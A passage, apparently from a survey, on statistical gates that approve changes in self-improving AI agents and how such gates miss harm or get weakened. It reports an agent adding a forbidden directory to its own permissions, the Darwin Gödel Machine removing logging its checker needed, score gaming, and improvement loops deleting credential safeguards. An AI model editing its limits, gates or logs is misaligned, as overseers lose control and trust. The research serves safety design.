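- the candidate breaks no more than a set share of the tasks that the incumbent solves.

With λ = 1, the second condition uses the probability of getting at least w wins from fair coin tosses. For a module with 8 wins and no losses, this probability is 1/256, or 0.4%, so the module passes a 5% test. For a second module with 28 wins and 20 losses, it is about 16%, so the module fails. With λ = 2, wins must make up more than two-thirds of the differences, and the test uses a coin that gives a win two-thirds of the time. The first module still passes, since (2/3)⁸ is 3.9%.

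Wang and colleagues compared this gate with the keep-if-higher rule in an agent that edits a document describing its own skills. They used five sets of tasks and four language models, and gave each gate the same number of proposed edits. Under the keep-if-higher rule, accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the tasks the agent could already solve. The new gate lowered this rate in 19 of the 20 combinations of task set and model, reaching zero in 13 of them, and left it unchanged in the other. Final scores were higher in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. Counting wins and losses without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points.

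This is a much better result for strict gates than in Wu and colleagues' simulations, where strictness reduced the final utility. One possible reason is that the usual rule let through so many damaging edits here that later edits had to build on a worse document. However, the paper gives only one score for each combination and no error ranges, so some of the apparent losses may be noise from run to run. Like the betting gate, SAGE reuses its validation tasks and controls the error of each comparison but not of the whole run.

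Strict protection of old successes can also leave no room for further progress. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a gate that requires gains on failed tasks and limits the average change on tasks the agent already solves. (The paper calls it Two-Gate, but it is unrelated to the rule that caps capacity.) Suppose the agent solves 95% of tasks, and its average score on those tasks may change by up to 5 points. A candidate can then raise the overall score by at most 5 points. The gate must allow for a possible loss of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points and perhaps 2 points of measurement error, which together exceed the largest possible gain, so it can never confirm an improvement. The paper shows that a gate can allow more progress if it measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the largest loss the rule permits.

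### Harm that a passed test can miss

Even a large test may not reveal rare accidents. If a new module completes 51,000 independent trips without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as one injury in 17,000 trips, at 95% confidence. That is about one injury every eight weeks at 300 trips a day. Even if the test included an injury, the gate might approve the module, because one bad trip hardly changes an average over 51,000. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit such catastrophic losses. A designer would need a separate test for severe harm, or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the module's average performance, such as the braking controller.

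Like proofs and capacity limits, the guarantee applies only to the score the designer chose. A gate that measures only whether trips are on time may approve a module that drives closer to people, or approve removing a safeguard that contributes nothing to the score.

Designers must also be clear about what they tested. Wu and colleagues' image test certified one trained model on a fixed pool of photographs. It didn't establish that the model would be better on new photographs, or that the same learning rate would produce a better model next time. If the gate keeps drawing from that pool and the proposer receives the results, the system may improve on those photographs without improving on others.

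Conditions can also change after the test. Thomas and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the future works like the past, and they note that advertising companies often retrain every day because conditions change. During the Christmas rush, the robot might share the aisles with temporary staff who move differently from the people in the recordings. A new error budget each season would not fix this, because the old recordings would still be poor evidence about the new conditions.

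Sometimes the candidate itself causes the change, as the fourth module does by taking the robot into narrow aisles. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a gate that tries to allow for this in software agents that edit their own harness. The gate runs both versions on the same tasks, calculates a lower bound on the candidate's gain, and subtracts ε × D. D measures how far apart the distributions of the two versions' scores are, and ε measures how strongly a change to the agent alters the tasks it will meet. If the lower bound is 0.03 and D is 0.05, the result is 0.01 when ε is 0.4, but −0.02 when ε is 1. The decision can therefore depend on ε, which designers may have no reliable way to estimate.

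The gate accepts a candidate if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance, so a change that makes the agent slightly worse can pass. Over repeated approvals, these small losses can add up. Wu and colleagues cite research on medical prediction software by Jean Feng and others, who call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

Each decision in Sengupta's system produces a certificate that records the verdict and the error budget used, so people can audit the run later. Sengupta built the gate from established statistical methods but leaves open whether the combination is safe when the agent generates its own proposals and changes its own conditions. With one model, the full system solved 28 of 52 software repairs and a control version solved 24. With another model, the counts were 34 and 29. Those runs left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long, and the improvements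 come from single runs. Even if the full system gained five repairs with the second model and lost none, chance alone would produce a result that good 3.1% of the time, which is above the 2.5% limit for a first attempt under Wu and colleagues' budget.

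## How strict to be and what strictness costs

A gate can make a mistake by admitting a harmful change or by refusing a useful one. If the warehouse robot's gate requires a 10% improvement in trip times instead of 5%, it will admit fewer bad modules but also reject more good ones. Testing each module on 2,000 routes instead of 500 would reduce both kinds of mistake, but every decision would take longer.

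Refusing a change can forfeit more than the benefit of that change alone, because later improvements may build on it, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Slow checking also has drawbacks. One robot had to keep further from obstacles because its governor checked less often.

### A ceiling on useful changes

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a March 2026 preprint, Arsenios Scrivens sets two conditions for a gate that runs indefinitely. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts proposal n if the proposal is unsafe, and let TPRₙ (the true positive rate) be the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Then

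- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … must be finite, which limits the total risk
- TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … must be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting useful changes.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is hard if safe and unsafe changes look alike to the gate.

Suppose the gate gives each of the robot's candidate modules a score. The scores of unsafe modules follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of safe modules follow the same curve shifted up by Δ, so Δ measures how well the score separates safe modules from unsafe ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is to accept every module that scores above some threshold t.

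Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An unsafe module passes with probability δ = Φ(−t), so −t = Φ⁻¹(δ). A safe module passes with probability Φ(Δ − t), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ). With Δ = 1, a threshold that lets through 1% of unsafe modules lets through 9.2% of safe ones. If the designer raises the threshold so that only 0.01% of unsafe modules pass, only 0.33% of safe ones do.

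Now suppose the designer allows a total risk B over N proposals, where B is the sum of the δs. Each further increase in δ buys a smaller increase in the acceptance of safe modules, so the best plan is to give every proposal an equal share, B/N. The TPRs then add up to at most

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ).

For a million proposals with B = 1 and Δ = 1, each proposal gets a risk of one in a million. Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.753, adding Δ gives −3.753, and Φ(−3.753) is 0.0000872. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept only about 87 of them.

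The separations that the author measured are much smaller. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, made random changes to neural networks that controlled three simulated bodies: a swimmer, a runner and an arm. The separations were 0.059, 0.062 and 0.091. The same formula with B = 1 gives these ceilings:

| Proposals | Δ = 0.059 | Δ = 0.091 | Δ = 1 |
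|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.17 | 1.27 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 32.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 87.2 |

A gate that accepted candidates at random would score 1.00 in every row. With the measured separations, the best possible gate of this kind is only slightly better than chance.

Scrivens proves that, in an endless run, the two conditions conflict whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. The proof uses an upper bound of the form TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where β is less than 1. For example, if δₙ is 1/n² and β is 0.75, TPRₙ is at most C/n^1.5. These bounds have a finite sum, so the expected number of accepted improvements is also finite.

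### Accepting only nearby changes

Scrivens proposes a verifier that measures how far a candidate's weights are from those of a controller already known to be safe. Suppose that controller stays at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios, and that moving its weights by a distance d shifts its path by at most L × d. Then a controller whose weights are less than m/L away can't reach an obstacle in those scenarios. The verifier accepts every candidate within this distance and rejects the rest, without running a simulation.

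Scrivens tried this on a controller with 240 weights that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, the ball had a radius of 0.0073. All 200 controllers drawn at random from inside it were safe. A distance check took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the full simulation.

The ball was much smaller than the random changes used to test the other gates. Those changes altered each of the 240 weights by about 0.01, for a total distance of about 0.01 × √240 = 0.155. That is 21 times the ball's radius, and the verifier would accept fewer than one in a million changes of this size. When the changes were about 30 times smaller, it accepted all 500. That test used an estimated value of L. With limits that Scrivens could prove, the radius ranged from 0.009 for a network of 84 weights to 0.00003 for one of 17,408.

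A system can move further by running the full safety test near the edge of one ball and drawing a new ball there. Ten rounds of this raised the robot's performance score by 10.4%. In a harder test, where a simulated arm had to avoid obstacles, one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks. These errors were possible because the method estimated L at each new centre instead of proving a limit on it.

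The test on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, also relied on an estimate. In *Information-Theoretic Limits*, Scrivens trained an adapter with 147,456 weights and counted a change as safe if it kept the model's perplexity, a measure of its errors in predicting text, below twice its value after training. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of 100 changes outside it, which the gate would have refused unnecessarily. Overall, the gate accepted about 35% of safe changes.

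This is weak evidence that the verifier can make a language model safe. A model can predict text well and still give dangerous instructions. Fifty successes are also compatible with an unsafe rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The stated margin and L give a radius of 16.31/0.168 ≈ 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53 for the test, so the result doesn't show that the uncapped radius is safe.

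Scrivens later applied the method to a model with 7.6 billion weights during 200 steps of adapter training. The distance check accepted 79% of the steps. The other 42 each required a safety test of ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed them all. Scrivens then repeated the training with 50 prompts per test. The distance check accepted almost as many steps, 75.5%, but the model failed 20 of the 49 safety tests and was unsafe at the end. The distance check's speed is therefore useful only if the slower safety test measures the right thing.

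### Where the argument is weaker

Both papers are preprints by a single author, and their conclusion that safety gates should use verification instead of classification is stronger than the results support. The distance check is itself a yes-or-no rule applied to a candidate's weights. The impossibility proof assumes that, given the information available to the gate, any region containing safe candidates also contains unsafe ones. The verified ball breaks that assumption because it contains no unsafe candidates. The important difference between the two approaches is how much information the gate has about where unsafe changes lie.

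More evidence can reduce the overlap for other gates too. Two of the three gates that Scrivens borrowed from reinforcement learning accepted no unsafe changes when they ran the full simulation, but all three made mistakes when they ran only part of it.

Scrivens reports that all 18 classifiers tested on the small controller failed the two conditions. One was clearly poor, accepting 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. But any gate with a constant, non-zero chance of accepting an unsafe change fails the first condition over an endless run, however small that chance is. A designer whose system will consider 200 changes and then stop may not need to meet either condition.

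The theorem does not apply to some slow risk schedules. If δₙ is 1/(n ln² n), starting from n = 2, the risks have a finite sum but fall so slowly that the accepted improvements can still add up without limit. Scrivens acknowledges this exception, but it offers little practical help because the finite ceiling still applies and allows at most 87 acceptances in the million-proposal example.

The preprint compares this 87 with about 500,000 for the verifier, assuming the verifier passes half of all safe changes. The earlier tests show that it can do this only if the changes are tiny. Half a million tiny changes may improve the robot less than 87 large ones, so the number of accepted changes is a poor measure of progress.

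The total risk B is also higher than the expected number of harmful changes, because δₙ applies only when a proposal is unsafe. If 1% of a million proposals are unsafe and the designer will tolerate one harmful change on average, each unsafe proposal can have a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. With Δ = 1, the gate could then accept about 3,200 safe changes instead of 87. The gate can therefore be less strict for the same expected harm if the proposer suggests fewer unsafe changes. The designer would need a reliable estimate of the unsafe share, and that share could rise if the proposer learned to exploit the gate.

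### Trade-offs in working agents

Experiments with software agents show that strictness can improve performance when the gate has good tests. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, built a gate for lessons that an agent draws from its own experience. Each lesson must state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how to check it. The agent tries the lesson temporarily on up to 40 tasks:

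- 8 on which it should help, where the average score must rise by at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1
- 16 designed to expose cases where it applies too broadly, of which at most 5% may fail
- 16 that the agent already solves, where the average loss may be at most 0.01.

One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a lesson must pass every task in the second group. If a lesson helps but fails in an identifiable kind of situation, the system may narrow the lesson's conditions and test it once more. For instance, a robot that learns to take the left aisle when the right one is blocked might then restrict the rule to times when the left aisle is open.

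In one run, the gate committed 104 of 380 candidates. It rejected 101 that had met the required gain but failed an average of 22.8% of the tasks in the second group. Removing that group of tasks raised the share of harmful updates among those committed from 3.6% to 10.6% and lowered success on a set of web tasks from 39.8% to 37.4%. Removing the option to narrow a lesson lowered success on the web tasks to 37.1%, so a gate that allows revisions may keep useful changes that a simple yes or no would lose.

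These thresholds are less strict than they look. A lesson that fails 10% of the time would still pass all 16 independent tasks about 19% of the time. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of the gate, which applies the limits to confidence bounds calculated from fresh tasks, whereas the standard gate applies them to simple averages. The method also needs tasks whose results a program can check, which are common in coding but rarer in areas such as giving advice.

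A different benchmark shows what happens when the tests predict later performance poorly. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, let agents learn trading skills over a series of simulated markets. After each decision to keep or reject a new skill document, they tested all the candidates on markets that had played no part in the choice. The table compares a loose acceptance rule with one that required an improvement and checked for losses:

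| Measure | Loose rule | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Validation agreed with later tests | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that later helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Beneficial candidates selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved the harmful updates mainly by accepting fewer updates overall. If the last two rows are shares of the same decisions, the stricter rule missed about 2.7 improvements for each harmful update it prevented. The trade-off was still worthwhile in the experiment, because the agents' average performance rose on both familiar and altered markets. But seven in ten of the accepted updates did not help later, and an even stricter rule would not make the tests more informative.

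A stronger proposer can make a weak gate's choices worse. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of candidates per decision from one to four, the best available candidate improved, but the gap between it and the selected one grew, and performance on altered markets fell.

Some systems stop improving because the gate has too little evidence to approve the good changes that the proposer produces. Cai and colleagues tested this with an agent that solved data-science programming problems. The agent proposed 288 changes to its own harness, and the gate approved two. In later tests on separate problems, about a third of the proposed changes appeared to meet the target, which was a gain of at least 5 points from problems the agent had previously failed and only a limited change on the rest.

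The gate rejected one change with an estimated gain of 14.6 points on its 48 problems because the lower confidence bound was only 3.8 points. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate problems. Some of the other apparent successes may have been lucky, since their estimates have wide error ranges. Even so, the designer of such a system would probably gain more from adding validation problems than from improving the proposer.

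Confirming an improvement also takes more test runs as an agent gets better, because the remaining gains are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of runs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's score and the maximum, so halving the gap at least doubles that number. In the testing scheme they analyse, both the number of problems and the number of runs per problem grow roughly as 1/u², so halving the gap could multiply the total number of runs by 16.

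### Small declines in medical software

Medical regulators have faced a similar choice for longer. A company may run a trial to show that a new drug is "not much worse" than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the previous one, small losses can accumulate, a problem known in drug trials as "bio-creep".

Software that updates itself can get worse through a series of small, approved declines. Suppose a program detects 90% of tumours, and the gate that approves updates accepts any version that detects at most 2 percentage points fewer than the current one. Five updates could lower the rate to 80%, even if every measurement is exact. A fixed minimum of 88% would prevent this, because it doesn't fall when a worse version is adopted.

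Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon simulated such approval policies in a 2021 paper, *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies with no guaranteed error rate over the whole run. They also designed two policies with such guarantees, one based on the number of bad approvals and the other on their proportion. Both controlled bio-creep without greatly reducing the approval of beneficial changes. The guarantees assume that the patient population and the source of data stay the same.

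US law has allowed a form of advance approval since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with its device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

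Much like a governor, a plan of this kind limits how the software may change and fixes the tests before anyone sees the candidates. Changes outside the plan, or to the plan itself, generally need a new application. The manufacturer proposes acceptance criteria and the FDA reviews them, but the guidance doesn't set one acceptable error rate for every device. Protection against bio-creep therefore depends on whether the criteria include a fixed minimum or a comparison with the original version.

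### Choosing how strict to be

A designer can start by comparing the loss from rejecting a useful module with the loss from installing a harmful one. Suppose a useful module adds 1 unit of value and a harmful one loses 10. If p is the probability that a candidate is useful, installing it gains value on average when p is greater than 10 × (1 − p), so the gate should require p to be above 10/11, or about 91%.

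Being able to roll back a module lowers that threshold. Suppose rollback works four times in five, about the rate that Qin and colleagues measured on their simulated robot, and removes 90% of the harm when it works. The expected harm from a bad module is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, and the required probability falls to 2.8/3.8, or 74%. This assumes that someone notices the harm in time. A module that sends private data to a stranger may cause all its harm before anyone can roll it back.

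The designer should treat severe harm separately, because a few mistakes can cause most of the damage. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, one learning method lost earlier skill in 20.8% of tests, compared with 23.6% for an agent that learned nothing. But its average loss in the worst tenth of tests was 12.7, compared with 7.5 for the agent that learned nothing. A gate that counted only how often performance declined would have ranked the learning method higher despite its larger losses in the worst tests. The warehouse robot's braking controller therefore has to stay in place no matter how well a module scores.

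The supply of fresh evidence limits how many decisions a strict gate can make. Under Wu and colleagues' error budget, one robot making 300 trips a day could complete about five tests a year that detect a 5-point gain in punctuality with the 80% chance of acceptance used earlier. A proposer that trains a module every night would have to use separate development data to choose which five to submit. A designer who needs more decisions could use tests that detect only larger gains, but the gate would then miss most smaller improvements.

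## Protecting the governor and its safeguards from approved changes

A gate protects the system only as long as nothing weakens the gate. If the warehouse robot's proposer could get the threshold for a near-collision lowered from 40 centimetres to 20, its modules could pass without driving any better. This could happen without any intent to cause harm, because lowering a number is much easier than training a module to drive better.

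A second gate could judge changes to the first, but if the system can also edit the second gate, it needs a third, and so on. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar regress in systems that try to improve their own method of improvement. A higher-level program can revise that method, but then the program's own design becomes the limit. For a governor, the regress is a safety problem. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the learnability floor, argue that a gate the agent can loosen or delete is merely "another object of optimization".

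### Three ways to stop the regress

The simplest solution is a fixed gate, which the improvement loop cannot edit. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes such a gate, which accepts a change only if it produces a strict, verified gain. The Two-Gate rule needs the same protection, because its guarantee fails if the system can loosen the rule. But the system also can't correct mistakes in a fixed gate. If the engineers forgot to count the robot's collisions with trolleys, a person has to fix the omission.

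The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more ambitious version in a 2014 paper on GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-architecture. GOLEM is an outer layer for a general-purpose AI. It searches for better programs to run the AI and estimates how well each would serve the original goals before installing one. Goertzel wanted the system to be "steadfast", meaning that over a long period it either keeps its original goals or stops acting. A steadfast system could therefore keep a mistaken goal. His argument that GOLEM would be steadfast is informal, and poor estimates could still lead it to install a harmful program.

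A second solution is to enforce the limits from outside the system. Wang and colleagues list several possibilities, including unchangeable monitors, external approval, hardware limits and cryptographic logs, and note that each has limitations. In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) found that telling an agent to leave its limits alone is much weaker than enforcing them externally. They studied Dispach, a program that gives each agent a tool for changing its own settings. In the incident that prompted their study, a user asked an agent to create a file in a directory where it had no permission to write. The agent added the directory to its list of permitted locations and created the file.

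The researchers protected six settings, such as who may message the agent and which commands it may never run. Some test requests named the setting to change. Others described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network. The table shows how often the main model saved a forbidden change:

| Protection | Request describes a goal | Request names the setting |
|---|---|---|
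| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Prompt that names the forbidden settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Prompt that describes the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Check in the editing tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt worked only against requests phrased in similar terms. With both texts in the prompt, 4 of 36 changes still got through, compared with 12 of 36 without a prompt in the same run. The check in the tool refused every forbidden change, whatever the request said. Across two models, it saved no forbidden changes in 167 cases, although the models attempted one in 65 of them. Counting attempts matters because a score of zero might only mean that the model never tried, as happened in an earlier test of Dispach's defences against hostile web pages.

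The sample is small, with six wordings of each type of request and repeated runs of each. For five of the six settings, the check blocks every new value, even a stricter one, because the tool can't always determine which value is stricter. It also blocks changes the owner requests in conversation, so the owner has to edit the file by hand. An agent with command-line access could edit the same file and bypass the check.

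A third solution lets the gate change, but each new version may accept only changes that the previous version would also have accepted. Even version 1,000 therefore accepts nothing that version 1 would have rejected. A short program can confirm that counting every approach within 50 centimetres as a near-collision is stricter than counting only those within 40, but no general method can compare two arbitrary programs in this way. A gate that relies on proofs may also run into the Löbian obstacle.

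Such a gate can never become less strict, so an accidental tightening is permanent. A designer might allow more freedom by requiring each version to agree with the previous one in 99% of cases. But small differences could add up, as in bio-creep, so comparing every version with the original would be safer.

In a 2024 paper, Goertzel proposed *metagoals*, goals about how a system's other goals may change. Some are meant to keep those goals stable, and others let them develop at a controlled pace. Goertzel uses fixed-point theorems, including one about contractions, which are processes that bring things closer together at every step. For example, if the first revision moves the goals by 1 unit and each later revision moves them at most half as far as the one before, the total movement cannot exceed 2 units. The proposal is theoretical, and applying it would require a reliable way to measure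 how far a real system's goals have moved.

### What recent systems may edit

Recent self-improving systems can change more of themselves than the Darwin Gödel Machine could, but they still keep some parts fixed:

| System | May edit | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code and tools | Procedure for proposing improvements, selection of parents, evaluation |
| Hyperagents | Agent's code and the procedure for proposing improvements | Selection of parents (in the main experiments), evaluation |
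| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents, the procedure for proposing improvements, and evaluators | Reference data, rule for replacing evaluators, scoring software |

A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent can rewrite both parts. To measure the benefit of an editable meta agent, researchers compared the full system with a version in which the original meta agent made every change. In one task, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median score over five runs rose from 0.060 to 0.372 with the full system, but only to 0.213 with the fixed meta agent. In another task, predicting paper acceptance, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.710 with the full system and stayed at 0.0 with the fixed meta agent. The second comparison exaggerates the difference in skill, because the starting agent scored 0.0 by giving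 answers in the wrong format.

Better evidence comes from moving the evolved meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 attempts they produced graders with a median score of 0.630, while the original meta agent's graders scored 0.0. Moving only the meta agent gave nearly the same gain, 0.620, but moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so the system had learned something general about making improvements. A governor that kept the improvement procedure fixed would have prevented most of that gain. In programming, the full system did about as well as the older machine, whose fixed procedure already worked well there.

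The researchers ran the agents' code in containers with no general network access and limited its time, memory and computing power. They also hid the final test tasks and logged every change. They acknowledge that hiding the tests doesn't stop agents from gaming the training score. The experiments measured performance, so they don't show whether the containers would hold an agent that tried to escape. Some hyperagents added their own performance records and long-term memory, and those records helped later versions improve. A governor should still keep separate records, because a hyperagent can edit its own. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed logging that its checker needed.

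### Letting the evaluator change

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the agents that judge other agents' work also evolve. The system divides each run into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one version of the evaluator grades all the work while other versions compete to replace it. The system scores these challengers on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as patches that people accepted or rejected in the case of a code reviewer. The best challenger takes over at the end of the epoch only if it beats the current evaluator on these examples.

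When the system compares a challenger with the current evaluator, it uses a cautious estimate of each one's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on its results. An evaluator that gets 8 of 10 examples right receives an estimate of 0.53, while one that gets 80 of 100 right receives more than 0.7. A challenger is therefore less likely to win through a few lucky answers. If the estimates are within 3 points of the evaluators' true scores on the full set, the new evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the old one. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from a lenient evaluator and a strict one aren't comparable.

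On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, the system's coding agent passed 82.1% of the tasks reserved for testing, compared with 75.0% for a system with the same underlying model but fixed evaluators. On Polyglot, the difference was smaller (71.7% versus 69.9%). In an experiment on writing scientific papers, the share accepted by a panel of AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. Because no humans were on the panel, this is weaker evidence that the papers would persuade human experts.

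Evaluators can also become too lenient with the agents they grade. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues kept papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewers were equally strict with papers by people and by AI.

The fixed examples prevent an evaluator from being promoted just for pleasing the agents it grades, but they protect only the qualities they measure. If the examples contain no sabotage, a code reviewer could become better at predicting which patches people accept and still miss sabotage. The evaluator and the coding agent also share much of their code, and 83% of the accepted code changes in the DeepSWE run affected shared parts. Freezing the evaluator during an epoch keeps such changes from affecting its grading in that epoch, but a later evaluator may inherit them.

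### Comparing an edited gate with a reference

An edited gate may still run but no longer do its job. For example, the robot could check the distance to every obstacle but brake only at 0 centimetres. In the 2026 workshop paper *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant*, Satyam Kumar, Kailash Talreja and Saurabh Jha propose a *semantic floor*, which checks that an edited safety gate still behaves like a reference gate. On the robot, the governor could run both versions on the same recorded approaches to obstacles and compare when they brake.

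Such a check is more informative than confirming that a particular line of code still exists. But *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) points out that a system can lose a safeguard without any change in its behaviour, because another safeguard still prevents the harm.

### How overlapping safeguards disappear

So and colleagues studied an assistant that keeps login details for several people in its notes. The assistant causes harm if it uses another person's account. Its instructions contain four safeguards:

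- an *owner label* on each note, naming the person it belongs to
- a *match check*, which allows a stored login only if it matches the requester's own
- an *account check* after logging in
- a *general rule* to use only the requester's logins.

The researchers tested all 16 combinations and set the limit for harm at 5%. The *safeguard margin* is the fewest safeguards that must be removed before harm exceeds that limit. These are some of the results with the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

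| Safeguards in place | Misuse | Safeguard margin |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 2 |
| All except the owner label | 0.8% | 1 |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% | 0 |
| Owner label only | 0% | 1 |
| Match check only | 0.8% | 1 |
| General rule only | 16.7% | 0 |
| None | 69.2% | 0 |

The full set has a margin of 2 because misuse rises above the 5% limit only if both the owner label and the match check are removed. With a limit of 10%, the margin would be 3. The assistant is as safe with the owner label alone as with all four safeguards, as long as the label keeps working.

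So and colleagues call a deletion *masked* if harm stays within the limit both before and after it. Ordinary tests are unlikely to detect one. If the misuse rate after the deletion is at most 5%, four independent tests have at most a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of detecting a new case. The measured rate of new misuse after masked deletions averaged only 1.6%, which lowers that chance to about 6%. A gate would need about 200 tests for an 80% chance of detecting a deletion that adds misuse in 0.8% of cases. Even a perfect measurement would cover only the assistant's present behaviour, while the margin depends on what would happen if another safeguard failed.

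### What different gates let through

The study used the credential task and a simulated service in which an agent clears old files and locks. The researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393, they proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard each round and recorded the gate's decision. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the instructions freely. Most loops lasted eight rounds and used 40 tasks per decision, about four of which were designed to tempt the agent into causing harm.

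The *greedy* gate accepted any candidate that solved more of the 40 tasks than the incumbent. The *paired* gate applied the same coin-toss test as SAGE to wins and losses. Five wins and no losses are enough to pass this test at the 5% level.

On the credential task, the greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions and the paired gate accepted 4%. Misuse rose above the limit in five of the six greedy loops, and four of them lost every safeguard. None of the six paired loops exceeded the limit. The greedy gate's final versions were no better at ordinary tasks, solving 35.8% compared with 40.0% for the original. Most of the greedy gate's acceptances were due to noise. It would have accepted about 36% of edits that changed nothing.

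The paired gate was safer mainly because it rarely accepted any edit. It accepted an edit that truly raised success by 7.5 points only 8% of the time, while the greedy gate accepted it 96% of the time. Because every round gave the paired gate another chance to make a mistake, its projected chance of losing protection rose from 19% after 64 rounds to 77% after 200.

The paired gate offers less protection when a safeguard makes the agent less successful. In one version of the file-clearing task, the agent had only three steps, so safety checks often left no time to finish. It completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all the safeguards and 100% without them. The agent lost protection in 7 of 12 loops under the paired gate, compared with 11 of 12 under the greedy gate. Deleting the checks did improve task completion, but the score gave little weight to the harm they had prevented.

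When a safeguard lowers task success, using more tasks per decision can make the gate more dangerous. Suppose asking the file's owner for confirmation causes 15% of tasks to fail and otherwise doesn't affect success. Removing this safeguard then produces the five wins needed to pass about 17% of the time with 20 tasks, and about 74% of the time with 40. In the experiment, at this failure rate, all six loops with 20 tasks per decision stayed within the harm limit, while all six with 40 exceeded it.

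Even when confirmation caused only 3.3% of tasks to fail, five of six loops lost protection with 120 tasks, while none did with 40. A simulator had predicted before these runs that larger batches would let the gate delete safeguards that cause fewer failures. The 120-task result is less precise because the researchers drew the tasks from a pool of 60, so some were repeated. Counting each task only once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances at the two failure rates they tested.

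### When another model takes over

Lost safeguards may start to matter when the operator gives the same instructions to a different model. One gate rejected any candidate that caused new harm on a test task, but it still accepted three deletions in a row, which removed three of the four safeguards and left only the match check. The final version misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. The original version caused no misuse with either model.

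The weaker model relied mainly on the owner label. Across the versions that different loops left, it misused credentials in 89 of 200 runs without the label, 9 of 40 with the label alone, and 2 of 200 with the label and at least one other safeguard. This model solved only about 5% of ordinary tasks, so switching to it is an extreme change. With two stronger models, the version that kept only the match check misused credentials in at most 5% of runs.

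The same problem can arise without a deletion. So and colleagues ran an existing prompt optimiser, GEPA, three times and scored it only on task success. All three final versions kept the credential rules word for word, but two had rewritten the notes template to include an instruction for the assistant to log in with the stored details. Neither of these two versions caused misuse with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, one caused misuse in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40, compared with 0 of 80 for the original. This case study had few harmful events, so it can't show how often GEPA would weaken a system.

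The experiments also don't show how often ordinary systems lose safeguards, since the researchers planted the deletions in most of the loops. Both environments had one kind of harm and four written safeguards. In some other tests, strong models avoided the harm even without written rules. The researchers recorded 177 predictions before testing them, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, seven held. Most of the others still had results in the predicted direction, but some gates that tested for harm protected less than expected.

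### Remedies and their costs

A governor can test for lost margin by removing one safeguard at a time. Before accepting a candidate, it runs a copy without the owner label, another without the match check, and so on. It accepts the candidate only if every copy stays below the harm limit. With exact measurements, every accepted candidate would have a margin of at least 2. But So and colleagues used 30 tests per safeguard, and with that many, a copy with a true misuse rate of 10% would pass about 18% of the time.

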